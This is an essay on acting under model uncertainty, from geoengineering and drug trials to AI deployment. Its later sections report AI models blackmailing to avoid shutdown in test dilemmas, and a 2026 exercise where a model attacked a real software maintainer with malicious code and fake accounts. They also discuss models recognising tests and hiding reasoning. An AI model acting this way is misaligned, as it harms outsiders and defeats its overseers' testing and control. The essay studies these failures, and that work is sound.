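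The burden of proof depends on what counts as the intervention, and people can choose different starting points:

| Starting point | Departures from it | Who has to show that they are safe |
|---|---|---|
| The pre-industrial atmosphere | Carbon dioxide emissions and reflective particles | Emitters, and anyone who wants to release particles |
| Present policies | Faster emission cuts and reflective particles | Anyone who wants either change |
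| The present temperature | Further warming | Emitters, and perhaps anyone who opposes particles that would prevent it |

Norman and colleagues use an atmosphere unpolluted by people as their baseline. A government that uses present policies as its baseline can apply the same rule to demand proof that emission cuts will not harm the economy. Sunstein's account of loss aversion explains why that baseline seems natural but does not justify it.

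The best reason to start from the pre-industrial atmosphere is that people know they can live in it, because farming developed over thousands of years with carbon dioxide near 280 parts per million. This supports putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants to add more carbon dioxide.

The track record is much less helpful for dealing with the carbon dioxide already in the air. With carbon dioxide at 426 parts per million, the planet is outside that record whether or not anyone adds reflective particles, and nobody can bring it back within the record in a few years. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* concludes that the precautionary principle requires decision-makers to review the relevant science thoroughly but then leaves them wide discretion. To use that discretion well, they would have to estimate how much harm each option might do and how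 likely that harm is, which requires the models that Norman and colleagues hoped to do without.

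## Decision rules for acting on a model that may be wrong

Someone who has to act on a model that may be wrong can use a decision rule that allows for its errors. If they can act in steps, they can also compare each result with the model's prediction before taking the next step.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose that a government can run a small programme or a full one. The small programme is familiar and is worth 5. The full programme is worth 10 if it works and −20 if it fails. Three candidate models give different chances of failure:

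| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the full programme fails | 2% | 10% | 25% |
| Expected value of the full programme | 9.4 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Value of the small programme | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Averaging* weights each model by the probability that it is right. With equal weights, the full programme is worth 6.3 and the government chooses it. If A and B have equal weights, the government switches to the small programme only when C's weight exceeds about 56 percent.

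Averaging requires exact probabilities, which scientists rarely supply. The IPCC, for example, uses "likely" for any probability from 66 to 100 percent. *Climate Change Assessments*, a paper on how to use such ranges in decisions, quotes the philosopher John Broome, whose advice is to use expected values anyway and "do your best with probabilities". The paper also describes two coins. One has landed heads in about half of 1,000 tosses, and nobody knows anything about the other. Someone who gives both coins a one-half chance of heads must be equally willing to bet on either, though many people would prefer the coin they know.

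*Maximin* needs no weights. Gardiner's version compares the worst outcomes, but when there are several models, the usual version compares expected values under the least favourable one. The full programme is worth only 2.5 under C, the least favourable model here, so the government chooses the small programme. The choice depends heavily on which models are on the list. If the modellers withdrew C because of a mistake, the full programme's lowest value would be 7.0 and maximin would favour it. *Climate Change Assessments* warns that listing every model consistent with the evidence can make the rule too cautious, and suggests keeping the list just wide enough for decision-makers to be confident that it includes the truth.

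Both rules treat the list as complete. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a criterion for people who fear that every candidate is wrong. It considers all other probability distributions too, but adds a penalty for their distance from the nearest candidate:

value = lowest, over every distribution p, of (expected value under p + λ × distance from p to the nearest candidate)

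The penalty is added to the value, so a far-fetched distribution is less likely to be the lowest. A small λ makes the penalties small and therefore represents a greater fear of error. The usual measure of distance is relative entropy. If a candidate gives failure a probability q and the alternative gives it p, the distance is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

With λ = 20 and model B as the starting point, the total is lowest when the chance of failure is 33 percent instead of 10. The full programme is then worth about 0, and adding the penalty of 4.0 gives it a value of 4.0. The same calculation gives 8.7 for model A and −2.5 for model C. The criterion uses the lowest of the three values, −2.5.

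| Rule | Full programme, all three models | Full programme, without C |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging with equal weights | 6.3, so choose it | 8.2, so choose it |
| Maximin | 2.5, so reject it | 7.0, so choose it |
| Misspecification criterion, λ = 20 | −2.5, so reject it | 4.0, so reject it |

In the last column, both remaining models favour the full programme, but the misspecification criterion still rejects it. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that maximin is the only version of their criterion that always follows the models when they agree. They therefore describe maximin as neutral about misspecification, meaning that it guards against choosing the wrong model from the list but not against the list lacking an accurate model. Their criterion approaches maximin as λ increases, and without C it switches to the full programme when λ reaches about 27. They also describe a less pessimistic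 version that averages the adjusted values instead of taking the lowest. It gives the full programme a value of 3.4 with all three models and 6.3 without C, so it rejects the programme in the first case and accepts it in the second.

The data do not determine λ, and the result also depends on the measure of distance. Using another measure in the paper means subtracting the variance of the outcome divided by 2λ. This would give the full programme a value of 4.98 under B, almost the same as the small programme's.

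The criterion also gives no protection against outcomes that every candidate model rules out, because relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives a positive probability to something the candidate rules out. If the chance of failure were zero in all three models, the full programme would be worth 10, however small λ was. The criterion would not have accounted for the reaction that Castle Bravo's designers left out. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues note that dropping one of their axioms allows finite penalties in such cases, but somebody would still have to think of the outcome and decide how large its penalty should be.

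The small programme does well here partly because its value is certain. If it left a chance of disaster, as weak emission cuts might, the criterion would lower its value too.

### How much less to do

Many decisions are about how strongly to act. *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (Brainard, 1967) showed that uncertainty about a policy's effect changes how much of it to use.

Suppose that a doctor wants to lower a patient's blood pressure by y points. A dose u lowers it by ku, where k has a mean of m and a standard deviation of s. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the doctor should minimise

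average of (ku − y)² = (mu − y)² + s²u²

The term (mu − y)² comes from missing the target on average, and s²u² comes from the uncertain effect, which matters more at higher doses. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

2m(mu − y) + 2s²u = 0

u = my/(m² + s²)

With m = 1 and s = 0.5, u is y/1.25, or 80 percent of the full correction. For a target of 10 points, a dose of 10 gives an average squared error of 25, compared with 20 for a dose of 8 and 100 for no treatment. If s were 1, the best dose would be half the full correction. The best dose never falls to zero, so the result supports reducing the dose but not withholding treatment.

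Uncertainty is a reason for caution only if it is about the effect of the action. If the patient's blood pressure also varies for unrelated reasons, that variation adds the same amount to the error at every dose, so the best dose stays the same. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), a paper from Australia's central bank, notes that economists long studied only this kind of uncertainty and so found no reason for caution in it.

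Central bankers like Brainard's result. The Banque de France quotes Jerome Powell, while he chaired the US Federal Reserve, advising doctors unsure of a medicine to "start with a somewhat smaller dose". According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), the economist Alan Blinder called the principle "extremely wise" but admitted that it was not robust. It can reverse in several ways:

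- **The action works best when the problem is worst.** Suppose that k is 0.5 when the patient needs a fall of 3 points, and 1.5 when she needs a fall of 17, with equal chances. The average need is still 10 and the average k is still 1, but the best dose is 10.8. If the drug were weakest when she needed it most, the best dose would be 5.2.
- **Too little is much worse than too much.** Suppose that k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and that any fall below 10 points is useless. A dose of 8 fails half the time. Only a dose of 20, twice the full correction, is sure to work.
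- **The problem may feed on itself.** Suppose that k is known to be 1, that a correction u costs 2u², and that whatever remains of a problem of size 10 is multiplied by a before next year. The harm each year is the square of what remains. If a is certain to be 1, the best correction is 5. If a is equally likely to be 0 or 2, it rises to 6.

Applying Brainard's rule to the climate therefore requires knowing which of these conditions hold. A possible threshold makes too little action much worse than too much, but a risky offset could also cross a threshold of its own.

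People who can act repeatedly can reduce the shortfall over time. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* finds that gradual adjustment is generally best. In the blood pressure example, if k varies independently from one treatment to the next, the doctor should correct 80 percent of the remaining gap each time. On average, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 2 and then to 0.4.

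### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible action has an extra disadvantage, because it prevents people from using what they learn later.

Suppose that a company can build a dam that would permanently flood a valley. Compared with leaving the valley alone, building now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period it brings either a gain of 50 or a loss of 40, with equal chances, depending on how valuable the valley turns out to be. The expected gain is

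10 + (50 − 40)/2 = 15

The expected gain from building now is positive, so a company that had to decide now or never would build. If it can wait, it gives up the first 10 but finds out which case is true. It then builds only in the good case, for an expected gain of 50/2, or 25.

If the company waited but learned nothing, it would still build in the second period, for an expected gain of 5, so the information is worth 20. Building now has an expected gain only 10 higher than waiting without learning, so the company should wait. If the first-period gain were 25, it would exceed the value of the information, and the company should build at once.

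The result depends on how good the information is. If a study of the valley were right only 80 percent of the time, waiting would be worth 16, barely more than building now. If nobody studied the valley, waiting would lose the first 10 and gain nothing.

Delay can also be irreversible. If the company had more than a 40 percent chance of losing the opportunity while it waited, waiting would be worth less than 15. Postponing emission cuts, for example, may take the climate past a threshold, but building a wind farm also commits money that nobody can fully recover. The argument therefore favours whichever choice leaves more useful options open, and the decision-maker has to work out whether that is acting or waiting.

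### Extending the tested range step by step

Instead of waiting for information, people can often get it by acting on a small scale. Two methods from computing make this precise.

*Trust-region methods* search for the best setting of a complicated system using a simple model that is accurate only near the current setting. The computer uses the model to find the best step within a set distance, tries it, and divides the actual improvement by the predicted one. If this ratio is close to 1, it accepts the step and allows a longer one next time. If the ratio is low, it shortens the next step, and if the result got worse, it also returns to the previous setting.

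Suppose that the true payoff is u − u⁴/4, which is highest at u = 1. The model is a straight line with the same slope as the payoff at the current setting. A common rule is to double the limit when the ratio is above 0.75 and cut it to a quarter when the ratio is below 0.25. Starting from 0 with a limit of 0.5, the search goes as follows:

| Step tried | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Ratio | Response |
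|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.97 | Accept, raise the limit to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.88 | −0.25 | −0.29 | Go back, cut the limit to 0.25 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.85 | Accept, raise the limit to 0.5 |

The failed step did no harm because the computer could undo it. With a real patient or planet, a step that overshoots may do lasting harm, so anyone who uses this method there has to be sure that each trial is reversible.

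*Safe Bayesian optimisation* rules out some trials in advance. It usually represents the unknown response by a Gaussian process, the kind of statistical curve that Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan used for the model discrepancy. This gives an estimate of how safe each untested setting is, with a lower bound. The method tries only settings whose lower bound is acceptable. Each result narrows the bounds for nearby settings, which usually makes more settings available.

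A simplified version, which assumes a limit on how steeply the response can rise, shows what the method depends on. In the earlier threshold example, x had to stay at or below 0.8, which meant keeping the forcing F below about 0.629. At F = 0.3, the edge of the tested range, x is 0.31, which leaves a safety margin of 0.49. If the operator assumes that x rises by at most 3 units per unit of forcing, x must stay within its limit up to F = 0.3 + 0.49/3, or about 0.46. The operator raises F to that value, waits for x to settle, measures the new margin and repeats the calculation. The next steps are to 0.56, 0.61 and 0.626, which approach the true limit without passing it.

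But the guarantee depends on the assumed limit on the slope being correct, and the slope measured between F = 0.1 and F = 0.3 is only about 1.05. An operator who thought a limit of 1.2 was cautious enough would calculate 0.3 + 0.49/1.2, or 0.71. This is beyond the threshold at 0.67, so the first step would make x run away.

### The TGN1412 trial

A drug trial in London shows the importance of leaving time between steps. It tested TGN1412, an antibody that directly activated T cells, a type of immune cell. Its makers hoped to use it to treat diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*). The first human volunteers received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, 500 times less.

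*Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) describes a trial in which staff gave eight healthy men infusions at ten-minute intervals on 13 March 2006. Six received the drug and two a placebo. All six men given the drug were ill within about an hour and a half of their infusions. Their immune systems had released large amounts of cytokines, molecules that drive inflammation, and within 16 hours their lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

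The factor of 500 protected only against errors in the dose, though it looked like a large safety margin. The prediction also assumed that human and monkey immune cells would respond alike, but the drug was probably far more potent in people. Attarwala lists some warnings, including a modest rise in cytokines in the animals and a mention of the danger in the investigators' documents.

Waiting two hours between volunteers could have limited the harm even without a better model, because the danger would probably have shown after one person had received the drug. According to Attarwala, the first volunteer was already showing symptoms when staff gave the last one the drug.

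CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that an expert group under Gordon Duff later recommended giving the first dose in such trials to only one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop. European regulators issued guidance in 2007. They revised it after a volunteer died in another trial, in Rennes, France, in 2016, according to *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*. Under the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), companies should reduce uncertainty "step-by-step". The guideline also covers precautions between one volunteer and the next, and between groups. The agency's announcement, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials* (2017), adds that the guidance includes rules for stopping a trial and for moving to the next dose.

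### When small steps fail

Staggered doses would have helped with TGN1412 because the harm appeared within two hours. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, caused harm much more slowly. Attarwala reports that animals had shown no toxic reaction to a hundred times the human dose, and that 43 patients treated for two or four weeks at first showed no liver damage. In the 13th week of a later trial, one patient's liver suddenly began to fail. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients became severely ill. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

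Expanding a treatment in steps protects people from a delayed harm only if the gap between steps is longer than the delay. If a drug harms people after 13 weeks, and researchers give it to one person, then to 10, 100 and 1,000 more at four-week intervals, all 1,111 will have taken it by the time the first person falls ill. To set a safe interval, researchers have to estimate how long the harm might take to appear, which is itself a prediction about untested conditions.

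Where there is a threshold, however, a series of harmless steps does not guarantee that the next one will be harmless. If the operator in the threshold example raises F from 0.3 in steps of 0.1, x increases by 0.12, 0.13 and 0.17, then runs away when F reaches 0.7. An operator who plots these growing increases gets some warning, but a process that begins abruptly, like boiling, gives none. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot, but where there is hysteresis, even a slight overshoot can prevent a return to the earlier state.

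Small trials also tend to miss rare harms, whether the product is a drug or an AI system released in stages. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial with 100 people has about a 1 percent chance of including such a case. If a million people then take the drug, it will harm about 100 of them. A larger trial makes researchers more likely to notice the harm before so many people take the drug.

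Running more separate trials does not reveal a harm that arises only when many people act at once. A thousand farms may empty an underground reservoir that one farm could pump from for decades without visible effect. Trials on a thousand reservoirs, with one farm on each, would all look safe. To foresee the shortage, someone would have to measure how fast rain refills the reservoir and compare that with how much a thousand farms would pump out.

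## How AI systems behave outside the conditions in which they were tested

Tests of an AI system can miss even a common failure if people later use the system in ways that nobody tested. Developers predict that the system will behave in use as it did in the tests, but they have little theory to support that prediction. Systems that write text or recognise images learn from examples, and nobody writes down the rules they end up following, so developers seldom have a known threshold, like the boiling point of a liquid, at which they can expect the behaviour to change.

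### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which developers trained or tested an AI system and those it meets in use. If x is an input and y is the right answer to it, the probability of meeting that pair is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y given x)

and either factor can change.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each stays the same. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays, which did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on new ones from the same hospital. It also cites US investigators who found that a self-driving car had hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

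In *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes. When a government changes a tax rate, a system that learned the old rate starts giving wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Repeating the old tests would not reveal this unless someone updated the answer key.

Deploying an AI system can itself cause a distribution shift, much as solar geoengineering would create the conditions in which its models had to hold. If a navigation app sends enough drivers down a quiet road, the road fills up. When an email service adopts a new spam filter, spammers rewrite their messages to get past it. Plaut also counts jailbreaks, prompts written to get around an AI system's safeguards, as distribution shift.

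Training on more varied examples narrows the gap between training and use, but Plaut argues that it can't eliminate the gap. He imagines a robot that learns to make coffee on a clear counter and later finds a vase in the way. The robot's training included no vases, so it is consistent with breaking the vase being bad, good or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training, but they couldn't add everything that might stand on a counter. Plaut attributes other failures to rare faults that were present all along, or to interactions between systems that are each safe alone.

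### What 3,000 tests without a failure establish

Suppose that developers test a system 3,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

The probability of seeing no failures in the tests falls to 5 percent when the failure rate is about 0.1 percent, so the developers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower than that. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

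The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of real inputs. Suppose instead that 2 percent of real inputs are of a kind that nobody tested. For all the tests show, the system might fail on every one of them, and the bound becomes

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

With a million uses a day, the developers could now rule out only more than about 21,000 daily failures, instead of more than about 1,000. Ten times as many tests of the old kind would lower the bound only from 2.1 to 2.01 percent. Just 300 tests of the neglected kind, all passed, would lower it to about 0.12 percent, because they would put the failure rate on those inputs below 1 percent. (The confidence is then at least 90 percent, since two separate bounds both have to hold.)

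The 2.1 percent figure is a worst case, because a system that does well on the other 98 percent of inputs will probably handle some of the unfamiliar ones too, depending on how similar they are to the tests. The share of untested inputs is a guess until people start using the system, and an attacker can make it as large as they like. If one prompt in 10,000 gets around the safeguards, 3,000 random tests have about a three in four chance of missing every such prompt, while an attacker who finds one can send it every time.

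### A bound on the error in use

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into classes, here only two, such as X-rays with and without pneumonia. Leaving out the extra uncertainty from small samples, the limit for a classifier h is

ε_use(h) ≤ ε_test(h) + d/2 + λ

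The terms on the right are:

- ε_test(h), the error rate in tests, which developers can measure.
- d, the distance between the test inputs and the real ones. Half of d is the largest change, between tests and use, in how often any two classifiers of the same type disagree with each other. Estimating it takes a sample of real inputs but not the right answers to them.
- λ, the lowest total that any one classifier of that type could achieve by adding its error rate in tests to its error rate in use. It is small if some single rule would work well in both.

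If the error in tests is 2 percent, d/2 is 5 percent and λ is 1 percent, the error in use is at most 8 percent. But nobody can measure λ in advance, because measuring it requires the correct answers for inputs from actual use.

Suppose an extreme concept shift reverses every right answer but leaves the inputs exactly the same. Then d is zero, and developers who looked only at the inputs would see no shift. A classifier that was wrong on 2 percent of the tests is now wrong on 98 percent of real inputs. For every possible classifier, the error rates on the tests and on real inputs add up to 100 percent, so λ is 100 percent and the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

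λ has to come from outside knowledge, as does the model discrepancy far from the data. Doctors know that pneumonia looks much the same in every hospital, which is a reason to expect a small λ for X-rays. The robot has no comparable knowledge of what its owner thinks of the vase. The theorem also covers only sorting into two classes, so it applies at best by analogy to a system that writes text and carries out long tasks.

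### Equal scores, different behaviour

A training process can produce many systems that do equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in other conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called such a process underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same image classifier dozens of times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting point and the order of the examples. The classifiers scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated ones varied far more. Systems for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed on pictures from a type of camera that was missing from their training data.

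Those classifiers were small by present standards, but the problem does not depend on size. A test cannot distinguish between two rules that give the same answers on it. Plaut describes an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95 percent of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall, still avoiding the enemies on the way. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same score in training, so more levels of the same kind would not have shown which rule the agent had learned.

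An agent that could detect unfamiliar situations could ask for help in them, but detecting them proved difficult in CoinRun. Plaut and his co-workers found that some of the more sophisticated detection methods did no better than asking at random. The best method gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every step, which worked because an agent that is still playing after a long time has probably missed the coin. This method would be of little use where pursuing the wrong goal does immediate harm.

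A recent experiment on language models suggests that developers can influence which of several equally good rules a system learns. Developers usually train a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between these two, in which models trained on documents discussing a "Model Spec", a statement of how a model should behave. After identical fine-tuning, two models could adopt different values depending on which Spec their documents had discussed.

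The differences in the 2020 experiments arose by chance, whereas Li and colleagues produced them on purpose. The extra documents supplied information that the examples lacked, roughly as O'Hagan's knowledge of friction did for the simple machine.

### Training on cases like the test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, defines a model's alignment as whether it reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given (AISI, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

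Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct this in one of the affected models, Claude Sonnet 4. Their test averaged three scenarios, in which the model could pursue its goal through blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. They compared several kinds of extra training, measuring the amount in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

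| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it declines and discusses the ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which it advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Both approaches seemed to nearly solve the problem in these results, but they differed in an automated audit that Kutasov and colleagues ran for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the advice conversations improved the audit results, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not. The advice conversations also gave the best overall result, although the AI faced no dilemma itself and took no action in them.

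Training a model on cases that resemble a test makes the test a less reliable guide to how the model behaves elsewhere. Misbehaviour nearly disappears in the test but continues in other situations, where it becomes harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues report the same pattern in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

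The advice conversations worked well only after a Claude model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's written principles, the last step in preparing them. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent, barely better than with no extra training, even though the conversations were still unlike the test. Kutasov and colleagues think the conversations worked because they taught the reasons for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself, though they admit that they do not fully understand several of their results.

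The audit was also a finite set of simulated situations, so the experiment shows only that good behaviour carried over from one kind of test to another, not that it carries over to actual use. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic too, so the company's own researchers evidently did not consider the problem solved.

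Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that improved a model's scores on public safety tests, covering ten failures such as deception and flattery. Picking the methods with the highest scores risks the optimiser's curse, but the improvements persisted on a test that the agents had not used, in longer audits and in models up to 4.7 times larger. The result may differ from Kutasov and colleagues' because Chen and colleagues tuned each method on several tests at once and then looked for the same failure again, whereas the audit of Claude looked for many others.

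### Replaying an attack

In July 2026 AISI gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had access to the open internet, and some of their safety filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* states that a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

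An AI model that attacks every system it finds in a cybersecurity exercise does no harm if all those systems belong to the exercise, but it affects outsiders if it has a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real.

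In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether it would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary, because the model can take in only so much text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real.

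They then let the model continue from that point, 25 times for each of nine numbers of additions. A simulator without internet access generated the results of the model's actions, so none of those actions reached anyone. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it went on with the attack just as often as before. With all 16 additions it continued in 25 runs out of 25, which puts the true rate in this scenario above about 89 percent, with 95 percent confidence. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three runs out of 25. (These counts include runs in which the model only prepared an attack.)

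Anyone who had tested Mythos 5 by asking it questions would have wrongly predicted its behaviour on a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to the task than to answering questions, but they lacked the details of the training needed to check this. Their suggestion would fit Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail by earlier Claude models, whose safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model could not use tools.

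How common the gap is in other models depends on what the models are asked. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they had said it would. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three.

Mythos 5's answers to this question also contained many bad arguments, all concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 percent of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12 percent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although Mythos 5 came into use in June 2026. Most of its training text was presumably older, so an ordinary date may have looked wrong only because it was unfamiliar.

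To see whether the incident was a freak, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, most of them several times. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at each model's written reasoning for statements that the results of its actions were made up, which they were:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were made up |
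|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

A low attack rate does not always indicate restraint. When Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not attack, their reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as the difficulty of opening an account, so they might attack more often where attacking is easier. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

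Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which are newer than Mythos 5, mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. They were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was a test of their alignment, so this may not be a sign of progress.

### Systems that recognise a test

Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45 percent of the time that it was an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer Claude models behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the test more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

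Better recognition of tests could produce such an improvement by itself. Suppose that a model misbehaves 10 percent of the time when it takes a situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, it misbehaves in 5 percent of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99 percent of tests, the figure falls to 0.1 percent. In real use, where neither suspects a test, both still misbehave 10 percent of the time.

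A clean test record is also weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested. Opus 5.5 made no attempt to deliver malicious code in 300 runs, which would normally put its rate below 1 percent. If it had recognised the test in 90 percent of those runs, only 30 would show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the upper bound on its rate in that situation would be nearly 10 percent.

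A system that recognises tests can behave differently because it is being tested, a problem that does not arise in ordinary extrapolation. Measuring the temperature of a pan of water does not change how the water behaves, so the modeller's only worry is that untested conditions may differ from tested ones. For years, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the laboratory test and cut emissions only while it lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

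Plaut treats the change from supervised to unsupervised use as a distribution shift, and a model that behaves well only under supervision responds to that shift. Making the test inputs resemble real ones would help, but only if the model cannot tell them apart. The distance d in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is large when classifiers can easily distinguish test inputs from real ones, and a capable language model may detect differences that its testers have overlooked.

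A model's behavior might also depend on its chances of success, which would be hard to reproduce in a test. After an earlier study of whether models would sabotage safety research, AISI warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of succeeding, and that AISI's methods might not detect this. AISI had not observed a model doing so.

A model can also look more dangerous in a test than it is, because it may attack when it thinks its surroundings are simulated and expects no harm to follow. This could explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, though they broke the rules of the exercise either way. But models also mistake real situations for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that a model showed signs of believing it was in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the company's internal use. They therefore advise testers to count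 bad behaviour as evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

Most of these measurements depend on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and that text is becoming a less reliable source. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. His team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly. If these methods also learn from examples, they too may be unreliable outside the conditions in which they were tested. Plaut makes the same point about using one AI system to supervise another, since the supervisor may also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

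## How far the arguments apply to deploying AI

An AI developer can copy a new system, run thousands of tests on the copies at once and often withdraw the system if it misbehaves, none of which anyone can do with a planet. But developers have much less theory than climate scientists do, and an AI system, unlike the atmosphere, may behave differently when it is being tested. The arguments about offsets, one-shot interventions and precaution therefore apply to AI only in part.

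### Matching the terms

| Term | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tested range | Climates in which people have compared predictions with measurements | Inputs, tools and permissions that developers have included in tests |
| Forcing | Added carbon dioxide | Training that rewards cheating, text that teaches dangerous skills, or access to powerful tools |
| Reducing the forcing | Emitting less | Closing the loopholes, removing the text, or granting fewer permissions |
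| Offsetting forcing | Reflective particles | Further safety training, or a filter that blocks harmful outputs |
| One-shot intervention | A programme that might cross a threshold | Releasing a system that could stop people from correcting it |

Forcing is the climate term that applies least well to AI. Climate scientists measure every forcing in the same unit, so they can estimate how much sunlight to reflect to cancel the warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide. AI developers have no common unit for the effects of rewarding a model for cheating and of training it to be honest. They can't calculate in advance how much safety training a model needs, so they have to train it and then test whether the training worked.

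It is also unclear when safety training counts as an offset. Reflective particles leave all the carbon dioxide in the air, whereas safety training changes the same network that the harmful training changed. It might therefore repair the fault, or only hide it in the conditions the training covered. One way to find out is to test the model in other conditions and see whether the old behaviour returns.

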